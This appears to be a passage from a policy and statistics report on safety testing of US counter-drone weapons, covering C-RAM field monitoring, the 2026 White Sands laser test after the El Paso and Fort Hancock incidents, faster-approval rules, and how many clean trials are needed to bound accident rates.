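### Monitoring in service

Real attacks provide evidence that no test range can, because the targets, the traffic and the neighbours are all real. Bloodsworth reports that the C-RAM office kept a team on duty around the clock to analyse every event, successful or not. The team normally finished analysing major events within 24 hours. The office also held weekly video calls with units in the field, and the team's findings led to design changes and new tests.

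This method is strong at finding technical faults because the team did not study only the failures that somebody complained about. It is less certain to find harm outside the base, since radar and firing data can show that a shell flew towards a village, but somebody has to go there to learn whether it hurt anyone.

Published combat totals are much less useful than this kind of analysis. Coyote, the Army's drone interceptor, has made 170 combat kills, according to The War Zone's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*. Neither that total nor the count of C-RAM intercepts in Iraq gives a success rate or a rate of false engagements.

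StrategyPage's *Mobile Centurion* (2008) claims that the C-RAM gun in Iraq could knock down 70 to 80 per cent of the rounds fired within its range. The claim deserves little weight because the article cites no source for it and dates the gun's arrival to late 2006, more than a year after the official date.

### Testing weapons that use AI

Testers need to evaluate a trained classifier on images and radar recordings that its developers did not use to train it. Otherwise it may score well simply because it was trained on the same examples. They also need to test it again whenever engineers retrain it, because training that corrects one mistake can introduce another. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required the services to test an autonomous weapon again after changes, including those caused by machine learning, to check that its safety features still worked.

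AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools, are harder to test. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rely on eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. One is that a system behaves the same way from one run to the next. An agent that remembers earlier events may also have changed by the time a unit uses it, even if nobody has updated it. Testers could then meet every formal requirement without having good grounds to predict its behaviour in the field.

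Richard and colleagues suggest making narrower claims and stating when the evidence stops being valid. For example, an army might approve an agent for one type of mission until its software, its tools or the threat changes. They exclude simple rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so their conclusions do not apply to the speed and path limits used to recognise a mortar round. The conclusions would apply if a base used an AI agent to decide which weapon should engage which drone.

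### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E that cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. Jones (2025) welcomes the change in *After DOT&E* as a way to reduce bureaucratic friction and focus the office on its legal duties. The services still run the tests, so a smaller oversight office does not necessarily mean fewer trials.

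The staff cuts at DOT&E leave fewer people to check whether those trials support the services' conclusions. DOT&E published its assessments of IFPC and the new radar in April 2025, before the cuts, so they don't show that the smaller office can do equally careful work. DOT&E plans to study the effects of recent reductions across the Pentagon's test workforce, and says that testing AI requires more expertise in software and data analysis.

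DOT&E also wants much less separation between manufacturers', development and operational tests. Combining them could find faults earlier and provide more data for the same money. But a manufacturer's trial with expert operators is weaker evidence of how an ordinary crew would perform, and evaluators need to make that difference clear when they pool the results.

### The 2026 memo on faster approvals

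On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a five-page memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. The main provisions appear in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026):

- A service must not repeat a weapon safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
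- Officials may give interim or conditional approval if testing supports a "low or manageable" risk.
- An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. A corrected copy of 5 November changed the route for sending completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers. Vincent also reports that officials record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" under the guidance.

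The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) identified more than 20 policy documents on counter-drone systems in the United States, some of them contradictory. Under a 2020 policy, officials had to buy equipment and test it in an operational setting before they could apply for approval to use it. Repeating an identical review adds little safety, and sharing an assessment can alert staff at every base to a hazard found at one of them.

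The case against sharing assessments depends mainly on what counts as the same use. The same gun may be acceptable in a desert but dangerous in a city. Sharing also spreads mistakes to every base that relies on a flawed assessment. The rules require officials to justify a refusal, so they may find it easier to say yes. The memo does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety, but that limit is useful only if officials feel free to act on it.

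Suppose a new system would prevent 0.15 injuries per attack, and a repeat review would delay its fielding by 30 days. If the review has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise injure two people, it prevents 0.1 injuries on average. Waiting for the review is therefore worthwhile only if the base expects fewer than about 0.67 attacks in those 30 days.

| Frequency of attacks | Injuries caused by a 30-day delay | Injuries prevented by the review |
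|---|---|---|
| One a day | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| One every 100 days | 0.045 | 0.1 |

Fielding a system quickly is clearly better at a base under daily attack, but at a quiet base it is worth waiting for the review. The memo's title refers to protecting "American airspace sovereignty", and bases in the United States have mostly faced unauthorised flights rather than attacks. The argument for urgency is therefore stronger at forward bases than at many of the places the memo is meant to protect.

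In April 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War (DoW), announced a study of how the services were following the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The study looked likely to provide an outside check on testing. In June the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) replaced that objective with a search for gaps in how well the systems work together. Such gaps can be dangerous, because a weapon that does not receive another system's tracks may fire without any record of a friendly drone nearby. But the new objective does not mention testing, so the evaluation may not examine whether the services' safety evidence is good enough.

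## The laser safety test at White Sands in March 2026

On 7 and 8 March 2026, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force tested whether the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL) could harm people in passing aircraft. No other test for danger to bystanders has been publicly described in as much detail. AMP-HEL is a version of the LOCUST laser made by AeroVironment (AV). Two mistakes with such lasers in Texas the month before had led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, to close airspace twice.

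### The February incidents

In early February the Pentagon lent a laser to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army post beside El Paso's commercial airport. Accounts differ on what it hit:

- Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser*, cite a source who said that it shot down four Mylar balloons.
- NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an official who said that CBP had fired at a suspected cartel drone. It now appeared to have been a party balloon.
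- A congressional aide told Reuters that CBP had reportedly brought down four suspected cartel drones, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).
- Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser did not hit a target.

The number four appears in both a balloon account and a drone account, so they may describe the same objects before and after someone identified them. The balloon account is the most credible, although it relies on unnamed officials. The administration publicly blamed a cartel drone for the airspace closure that followed.

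Late on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso up to 18,000 feet, saying the closure would last ten days. It reopened the airspace about eight hours later, after medical evacuation flights had diverted to a city 45 miles away. Muntean and colleagues report that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks on 20 February, and that the FAA closed the airspace because the Pentagon wanted to use the laser sooner. The FAA had already warned that nobody had shown the laser to be safe near commercial flights, an aide told Reuters. The FAA reportedly lifted the closure on condition that the Pentagon delay further testing until a safety review.

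About two weeks later, before the FAA had finished that review, soldiers near Fort Hancock, 50 miles from El Paso, shot down a CBP drone. A preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the Pentagon about the flight, so the military treated the drone as unknown, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The FAA learned of the shot only afterwards, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas*. In a joint statement, the three agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said no commercial aircraft had been nearby.

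The agencies disagreed about what the law required. Pentagon officials said they had to coordinate with the FAA but did not need its approval, according to AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone*. Senator Maria Cantwell replied in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that CBP's use of the laser without adequate coordination had "likely violated the law". According to Cantwell, leaders of all three agencies acknowledged at a classified briefing on 4 March that there had been serious failures between them, although Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had said he did not think poor communication caused the El Paso closure.

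### What the testers did

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Task Force, FAA to Test Counter-Drone Laser*, the Pentagon said the test aimed to measure the laser's effect on aircraft materials, check its automatic shut-off and collect data for an analysis of the danger to aircrews' eyes.

| Aim | What the testers did | What officials reported |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to aircraft | Fired at a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage for up to 8 seconds at the laser's maximum effective range | No structural damage |
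| Automatic shut-off | Flew several aircraft behind simulated targets | The system stopped the operator from firing |
| Eye safety | Collected data for later analysis | No public result |

Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, told DefenseScoop that the test had "absolutely met the two objectives" set by the FAA. He was referring to the damage and shut-off tests, so his statement does not establish that the laser is eye-safe. The Pentagon has not released the results, and officials have not said how many shots the testers fired or how many times aircraft flew behind the targets.

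### What the fuselage result supports

Eight seconds is a long exposure for an aircraft that only crosses the beam. A steady beam 10 cm wide would hit any one point on the skin of an airliner moving at 70 m/s for about 0.0014 seconds. The exposure could be longer because the laser follows its target. For example, a drone 1 km away crossing at 15 m/s stays in line with an airliner 5 km away moving in the same direction at 75 m/s, so a laser tracking the drone could stay on the airliner. The exposure could also be much longer if the laser locked onto the aircraft itself.

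The result is weaker evidence about aircraft closer to the laser. A task force spokesperson said that the laser had caused no structural damage "even at full intensity", but a full-power beam is less intense at long range. By the simple laser-heating model used earlier, a 20 kW beam could shine on 1 mm thick aluminium for 8 seconds without melting it only if the spot were at least 30 cm wide. At half the distance, the spot could be half as wide and four times as intense, and the metal would reach its melting point in 2 seconds. These figures are illustrative, since the real range and spot size are not public.

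McLellan said the testers fired from various distances. If the closest shots also lasted several seconds and did no damage, they would largely answer this objection, but he did not give the distances or durations.

Aircraft behind the target are at less risk of structural damage. Westman, the AV engineer, explains that the laser focuses its beam at the target's distance. A few hundred metres further on, the intensity falls by about a factor of ten. This supports McLellan's argument that the energy dissipates, but a tenfold reduction does much less to protect eyes. If the beam delivers 255 W/cm² at its focus, a tenfold drop leaves about 25 W/cm², roughly 5,000 times the ten-second eye-safety limit mentioned earlier. The limit is higher for briefer exposures, but even for a millisecond it is not thousands of times higher.

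"Structural damage" also leaves out parts of an aircraft that are easier to harm than its skin, such as sensors and windows. DefenseScoop could not establish whether the testers had examined all the systems that keep an airliner flying. A fuselage on the ground carries no flight loads. In flight, cabin pressure could open a weak spot that looked harmless on the range, although the airflow would cool the metal.

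AV's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, made a much stronger claim, that the tests demonstrated that the system "cannot and will not defeat or harm a commercial airliner". The fuselage result does not support "cannot", because it covers one type of aircraft and the only shots officials described in any detail were at one range. When an interviewer asked whether the laser could disable and crash an airliner, Nawabi answered that its designers had built it "to not make mistakes like that". His answer was about whether the laser would fire at an airliner, and the evidence for that comes from the shut-off test.

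### What the shut-off result supports

On the second day, the laser tracked simulated targets while aircraft flew behind them. When the system detected an aircraft's ADS-B signal, it blocked the laser from firing, even though the laser was still tracking a suspected hostile drone. McLellan said this had worked in several scenarios and at several ranges.

An unplanned event provided further evidence. The laser shut down while it was tracking a target without firing. The testers did not at first know why, but they found that an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, far outside the range, had come within about one degree of the laser's line of sight. McLellan called this a "tipping point" because it showed the FAA that the inhibit was real. It is good evidence because nobody had prepared the aircraft or told the crew to expect it. But it was a single case, and testers would also need to know how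 many other aircraft came that close without triggering a shut-down.

The shut-down was safe but unnecessary, because the laser could not have reached the Albuquerque aircraft. Such interruptions may be rare. If 40 aircraft are within radio range, spread evenly around the horizon and no more than 10° above it, the chance that at least one is within a degree of a given line of fire is about 3 per cent. The testers' confusion is a more practical concern, because a crew whose weapon stops without explanation during an attack may try to override the inhibit.

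The clearest result applies to aircraft that broadcast ADS-B. Many military aircraft do not broadcast it, which matters more at a forward base than on the Texas border, and neither does an airliner with a failed transmitter. The inhibit may also protect some aircraft that send no signal, since McLellan said that the trial had included "unknown aircraft" and Westman describes a command system that also uses radar to block shots. There is little public evidence of this, because nobody has said whether the unknown aircraft had their transmitters switched off.

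An operator was present throughout, and the test measured whether the software would block a person's attempt to fire. The same mechanism could block a shot in fully automatic mode, so that part of the result may apply there too. But the public accounts contain no evidence about how well the software would choose targets by itself.

AV's own figures are limited evidence that the laser is safe to fire near other aircraft. Westman writes that the LOCUST team has held more than 66 test events in four years and engaged over a thousand drone targets "without incident", but he doesn't say how many of those engagements had another aircraft near the line of fire. AeroVironment's *AV’s LOCUST Demonstrates Landmark Capability at White Sands with JIATF-401 and FAA* (2026) claims that the laser is proven in "the most complex airspace environment in the world". The same release says the finding of no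 harm to civilian aircraft came from "controlled evaluation scenarios", which is a more accurate description of a trial on a military range.

### Whether the shut-off would have prevented the February errors

At El Paso, the operators apparently mistook balloons for drones. Balloons do not broadcast ADS-B, so the inhibit would not have stopped the operators from firing at them. The more serious danger was hitting an airliner behind the balloons, which the inhibit could have prevented.

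At Fort Hancock, the target was a friendly drone. TWZ reports that it was small, and small drones usually do not transmit ADS-B. The shut-off would not have protected the drone unless it was transmitting. Even then, the result would depend on whether the software treats a signal from the target like one from an aircraft behind it. Public accounts of the test describe only aircraft behind the target. A phone call from CBP before the flight would have been a much more reliable safeguard.

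The test therefore addressed the FAA's doubt about the danger to airliners, which had led to the airspace closures, but probably not the reason the laser fired at the wrong objects. In her letter, Cantwell asked the agencies to fix their coordination. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate that coordination jointly, as her office announced in *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures* (2026). McLellan said after the test that the agencies were "much less at odds" and that using these systems inside the United States would take extensive coordination.

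### The April agreement

On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced that they had completed a safety assessment and signed an agreement. They said that proper controls were in place and that the lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, went further, saying the lasers "do not present an increased risk to the flying public". Read literally, his statement means that they add no risk. The published evidence better fits the joint statement, which leaves open that some risk may remain.

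The FAA's conclusion still deserves weight because the agency does not build or use the weapon, had resisted the laser's use in February, and saw the demonstrations. The White Sands demonstration convinced the agency, and the agreement sets out precautions for using the lasers, according to an Associated Press report carried by Audacy (2026). But outsiders can't check whether those precautions address the gaps in the test, for example by keeping the laser away from aircraft that send no signal. The task force declined to provide the agreement, and the FAA did not immediately respond to a request for it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026).

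The conclusion also covers only people in aircraft. Neither agency reported a finding about wreckage from drones the laser brings down, which could matter more to people living beside a base.

### Use since the test

The border task force used the laser again on 25 and 26 August, shooting down three drones in Texas's Rio Grande Valley. Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) said it had judged them hostile because they directly supported activities that physically threatened troops and border agents, but it published no evidence that would let others check that judgement. Stone (2026), in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*, notes that the military did not give the exact location or say which side of the border the drones were over.

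By early September the laser had destroyed 11 drones in ten days, and officials reported a drop of about 75 per cent in suspected drone activity (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). They acknowledged that drone operators might have changed their routes. Even if the laser caused the drop, that would be evidence of deterrence, not safety. The reports mention no harm to aircraft and no further friendly drones shot down, which is encouraging, but 11 engagements are too few to show that such mistakes are rare. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) adds that the military now coordinates regularly with the FAA, which addresses one of February's failures more directly than the shut-off does.

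The lasers are also moving to busier places. Altman (2026) reported in *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* that the Space Force planned in September to install them at Cape Canaveral. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate* that by early November a LOCUST was guarding President Trump's estate in Florida. The estate is a few kilometres from West Palm Beach's airport, so the inhibit will have to work around far more air traffic there than in the desert.

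The task force is also trying out lasers and microwave weapons at several military bases. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said in August that both could defeat a drone, but that the military still had to learn how to use them well in real operations, according to DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026). The first laser the Army has selected for regular service could finish testing by early 2028, according to Bernstein's *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (2026). That leaves time to run trials with aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B and to publish the results.

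## How many trials it takes to show that an accident is rare

The border laser shot down 11 drones in ten days without any reported harm to an aircraft. Even if 24 per cent of its shots caused an accident, it would still fire 11 shots without one about one time in 20. A short record without accidents therefore can't rule out an unacceptably dangerous weapon. The same reasoning gives the number of trials that testers need before they can call an accident rare.

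### Accidents per engagement

Suppose every engagement has the same chance p of hurting a bystander. One engagement is clean with probability 1 − p, so n engagements in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the accident rate at which a clean run would be too unlikely to believe. By convention they usually set that limit at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

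p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the upper confidence bound, the highest accident rate compatible with the results at 95 per cent confidence. The table also shows the ammunition needed if each trial uses a 300-round burst.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the accident rate | Shells fired |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 90,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 9 million |

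After 30 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could be 9 per cent or zero, so the bound is not an estimate of that rate. Ninety-five per cent confidence means that a system with an accident rate at or above the bound would have at least one accident in at least 95 per cent of 30-trial tests. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the bound.

A long test also rejects many good systems. If a system's true accident rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 78 per cent chance of at least one accident in 2,995 trials. A system needs a true rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of passing.

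Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000 engagements, accidents are not very rare for a busy system. If a base has 200 engagements a year, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 per cent. Across ten such bases it is 86 per cent.

The platoon sergeant reported no civilian casualties in nearly 200 C-RAM engagements in Iraq, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the chance of such casualties per engagement. At 200 engagements a year, that would allow up to three accidents a year. AV claims more than a thousand laser engagements "without incident". If every one of them could have harmed an aircraft, the upper bound on the chance of harming one is 0.3 per cent. If another aircraft was near the line of fire in only 50 of them, the bound rises to about 6 per cent.

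### False engagements while the system stands watch

A base-defence system spends nearly all its time watching the sky. It could fire at a friendly aircraft on a day when nobody attacks, so the natural measure of this risk is false engagements per year. If they happen at a steady average rate λ, the chance of none in a period t is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives

λ = 3.0 ÷ t

Two weeks without a false engagement is compatible with a rate of up to about 78 a year. Three months without one lowers that limit to 12 a year, and three years lowers it to one. Three identical systems could reach the same limit in one year if they ran the same software in similar traffic.

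Carmakers face almost the same problem with automatic emergency braking, which can brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the safety standard ISO 21448 handles this. In the standard's example, unwanted braking must happen no more often than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The standard converts that limit into a distance that test cars must drive, using the same formula with kilometres in place of years. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten the driving and found that none could fully replace it.

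Testers can also count harmless tracks. The earlier comparison of lives saved and lost allowed one false engagement per 67,000 harmless tracks at a base under daily attack, and one per 6.7 million at a base attacked every 100 days. At 1,000 tracks a day, testers would need about 200 days without a false engagement to show that a system meets the first limit. They would need 55 years to show that it meets the second, which applies to the base where a mistake is harder to justify.

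Engineers have long measured these two kinds of risk differently. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a failure rate over time for equipment that continuously controls something dangerous. They suggest the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shut-down. A C-RAM gun needs both measures because it watches continuously and fires on demand.

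One test cannot efficiently measure both the rate of accidents during real engagements and the rate of false engagements. If a live-fire trial lasts ten seconds, 1,000 trials provide less than three hours of watching for false engagements, while a year of watching with the gun disabled includes no shots. The relative size of the two risks also depends on how many engagements a base has. If one in 1,000 real engagements causes an accident and a false engagement occurs once every five years, a base with 200 real engagements a year can expect 0.2 of each annually. At a base with two real engagements a year, false engagements are 100 times as frequent as accidents during real ones.

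### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not make the same result more likely in the next trial. Suppose testers run 300 engagements in ten sessions of 30, using one lot of shells in each session. In the extreme case, all the engagements in a session would turn out the same way, so the testers would have only ten independent results and the bound would be 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Testers can reduce this problem by varying the lots, crews and weather between trials. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derives cautious bounds for correlated results, so testers need not assume independence.

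The software also has to stay the same, since trials before an update are evidence only about the old version. If the maker updates a system every six months, a single installation can never accumulate the three years without a false engagement needed to show that the rate is below one a year. Six months without one shows only that the rate is below six a year. An update may correct a known danger, but it also makes the Army's evidence about unknown ones out of date.

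The third assumption is that the trials match the operational profile, which is the mix of targets, bystanders, weather and traffic that the system meets in use. If 5 per cent of real engagements are against low drones, and one in ten of those engagements hurts somebody, the overall accident rate is at least 1 in 200. Three thousand accident-free trials against high targets would wrongly give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, because none of them would have tested the system against low drones.

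Testers must also notice every accident. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 6 ÷ n. False engagements can be especially hard to recognise, because shooting an object down destroys some of the evidence of what it would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that it needed to brake, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

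### How one accident changes the bound

If one trial in n ends in an accident, testers look for the rate at which a result this good or better would have a 5 per cent chance. They add the probability of exactly one accident to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 4.7 ÷ n.

| Accidents | Bound after 30 trials | Bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
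|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.6% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 2.1% | about 6,290 |

One accident therefore makes the required test nearly 60 per cent longer, but does not prove that a system is unacceptable. The time needed to show that there is less than one false engagement a year rises from three years to 4.7.

These figures hold only if testers count every trial. A system with an accident rate of 1 in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an accident. If testers may start again after each failed attempt, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. Engineers may reasonably restart after correcting a fault, but the new version then needs its own trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction could make a system much less reliable, and that only a long run without failure afterwards gives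 strong evidence that it did not.

The type of failure also affects how many trials are needed. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that either lets a self-driving car's plan go ahead or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). Whether the assessor distinguished between these failures did not change the required number of trials if none had occurred, but it made a large difference after a single failure. In one case, no number of further trials without failure restored the assessor's confidence.

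That extreme result comes from a cautious assumption. The assessor had set a minimum for the total failure rate but none for each type of failure, so a good monitor might only ever miss dangers and never intervene needlessly. In that case, one needless intervention would prove that the monitor was not good. Once the assessor also assumed that even a good monitor must occasionally fail in each way, a finite number of clean trials was enough. If a log records only "failure", readers can't see this problem and the evidence can look stronger than it is, which is another reason to count false engagements and missed attacks separately.

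### The limits of testing alone

Two papers from the early 1990s showed how quickly the amount of testing required becomes impractical for the most demanding systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

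Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run cleanly for time t₀ will run cleanly for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent.

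Both papers also reject some apparent shortcuts, such as correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. That 3.6-fold improvement took nearly 12 times as much testing, because frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer to find. Butler and Finelli applied the same kind of extrapolation to an experimental program. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight-control target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

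Another shortcut, combining several programs and assuming that they fail independently, can underestimate how often they fail together. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong together, independence implies about three system failures in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicted. The same objection applies to multiplying the error rates of a base's radar classifier and its camera. To show that both rarely fail together, testers have to observe them together, which takes as many trials as testing the whole system.

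Base defence seldom needs figures as extreme as 10⁻⁹. One false engagement a year is about one per 10,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testers can demonstrate that rate with a few systems in a few years. Demonstrating a rate of one per century is harder, because it takes 300 system-years without a false engagement, such as 50 systems watching for six years with no software changes. The classic papers are therefore a strong argument against claims of near-perfect safety, but not against measuring the risk.

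In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea of a universal limit and wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. In 2014 Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers could quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

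### Using what engineers already know

The 3 ÷ n rule leaves out what engineers knew before the first trial. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible accident rates, and updates it with the results. But a few trials without an accident barely change this distribution, so the estimated accident rate can depend mainly on the shape of the prior.

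Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90 per cent confidence that the design meets a strict goal. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. After n clean trials, the lowest confidence that the rate is below a limit p is

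θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the design goal and θ is the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that the system meets it. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a system that meets the goal has a rate of exactly ε and one that misses it has a rate just above p, where the miss is hardest to detect.

For a C-RAM gun, p might be 1 accident in 1,000 engagements and ε might be 1 in 100,000. The table shows how many trials without an accident an assessor would then need for 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 1,000.

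| Confidence before testing that the gun meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | 5,191 |

The strong prior replaces more than 2,200 of the 2,995 trials with a belief that the gun is already 100 times better than necessary. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no trials. Assessors using this method therefore have to justify the prior rather than the size of the test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, testers would need 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method, 69 million with a strong prior and 476 million with a weak one.

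They suggest that a strong prior could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify separately from the main software. A good record on earlier projects is weaker support. If a developer's last five systems all met their safety goals, and the assessor knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one a 6 in 7 chance (86 per cent) of meeting its goals. Even that figure assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones and that somebody confirmed all five met their goals. It would be hard to defend 90 per cent confidence that a gun causes no more than 1 accident per 100,000 engagements when nobody has published a failure rate for its self-destruct shells.

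Accidents can also remove the advantage of a strong prior. In an example with 43 recorded deaths, Zhao and colleagues found that the conservative method required about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

### Reusing a record from somewhere else

A service record can supply far more exposure than a trial. The best example is the collision-avoidance systems on airliners, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them whether to climb or descend. The equipment broadcasts a report every time it issues such an instruction, so agencies can study its behaviour without relying on pilots to report problems. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours. That rate depends on air traffic control and pilots as well as the equipment.

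C-RAM has a much shorter record, and the army may want to use it at a different kind of base. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a record from one setting should count in another. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Given those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer scenarios without one.

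Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 if there is no winter record, and 90 per cent confident if there are also 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure.

Here, the army assumes that the new setting is no worse than the old one, and this assumption takes the place of the missing trials. It might be reasonable when an army moves a gun from a town to an empty desert, but it would be false for a move from the desert to a busy port, where the old record would be little or no evidence of safety around aircraft. The ratio of about eight to one comes from one set of beliefs about cars, so an army would have to calculate its own.

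### Making rare accidents common in simulation

Importance sampling makes the dangerous situation common in a simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose an aircraft passes close to the line of fire in 1 of every 1,000 real engagements, and accidents happen only then. Testers could put an aircraft there in half of the simulated engagements, which is 500 times too often, and count each accident as 1/500 of one. If 10,000 runs produce 50 accidents, the estimated accident rate is

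50 ÷ 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce the same 50 accidents. The method avoids those runs by assuming that the simulation behaves like the real system and that aircraft are nearby in 1 of every 1,000 real engagements. If aircraft pass that close in 1 of every 100, the true accident rate is ten times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error.

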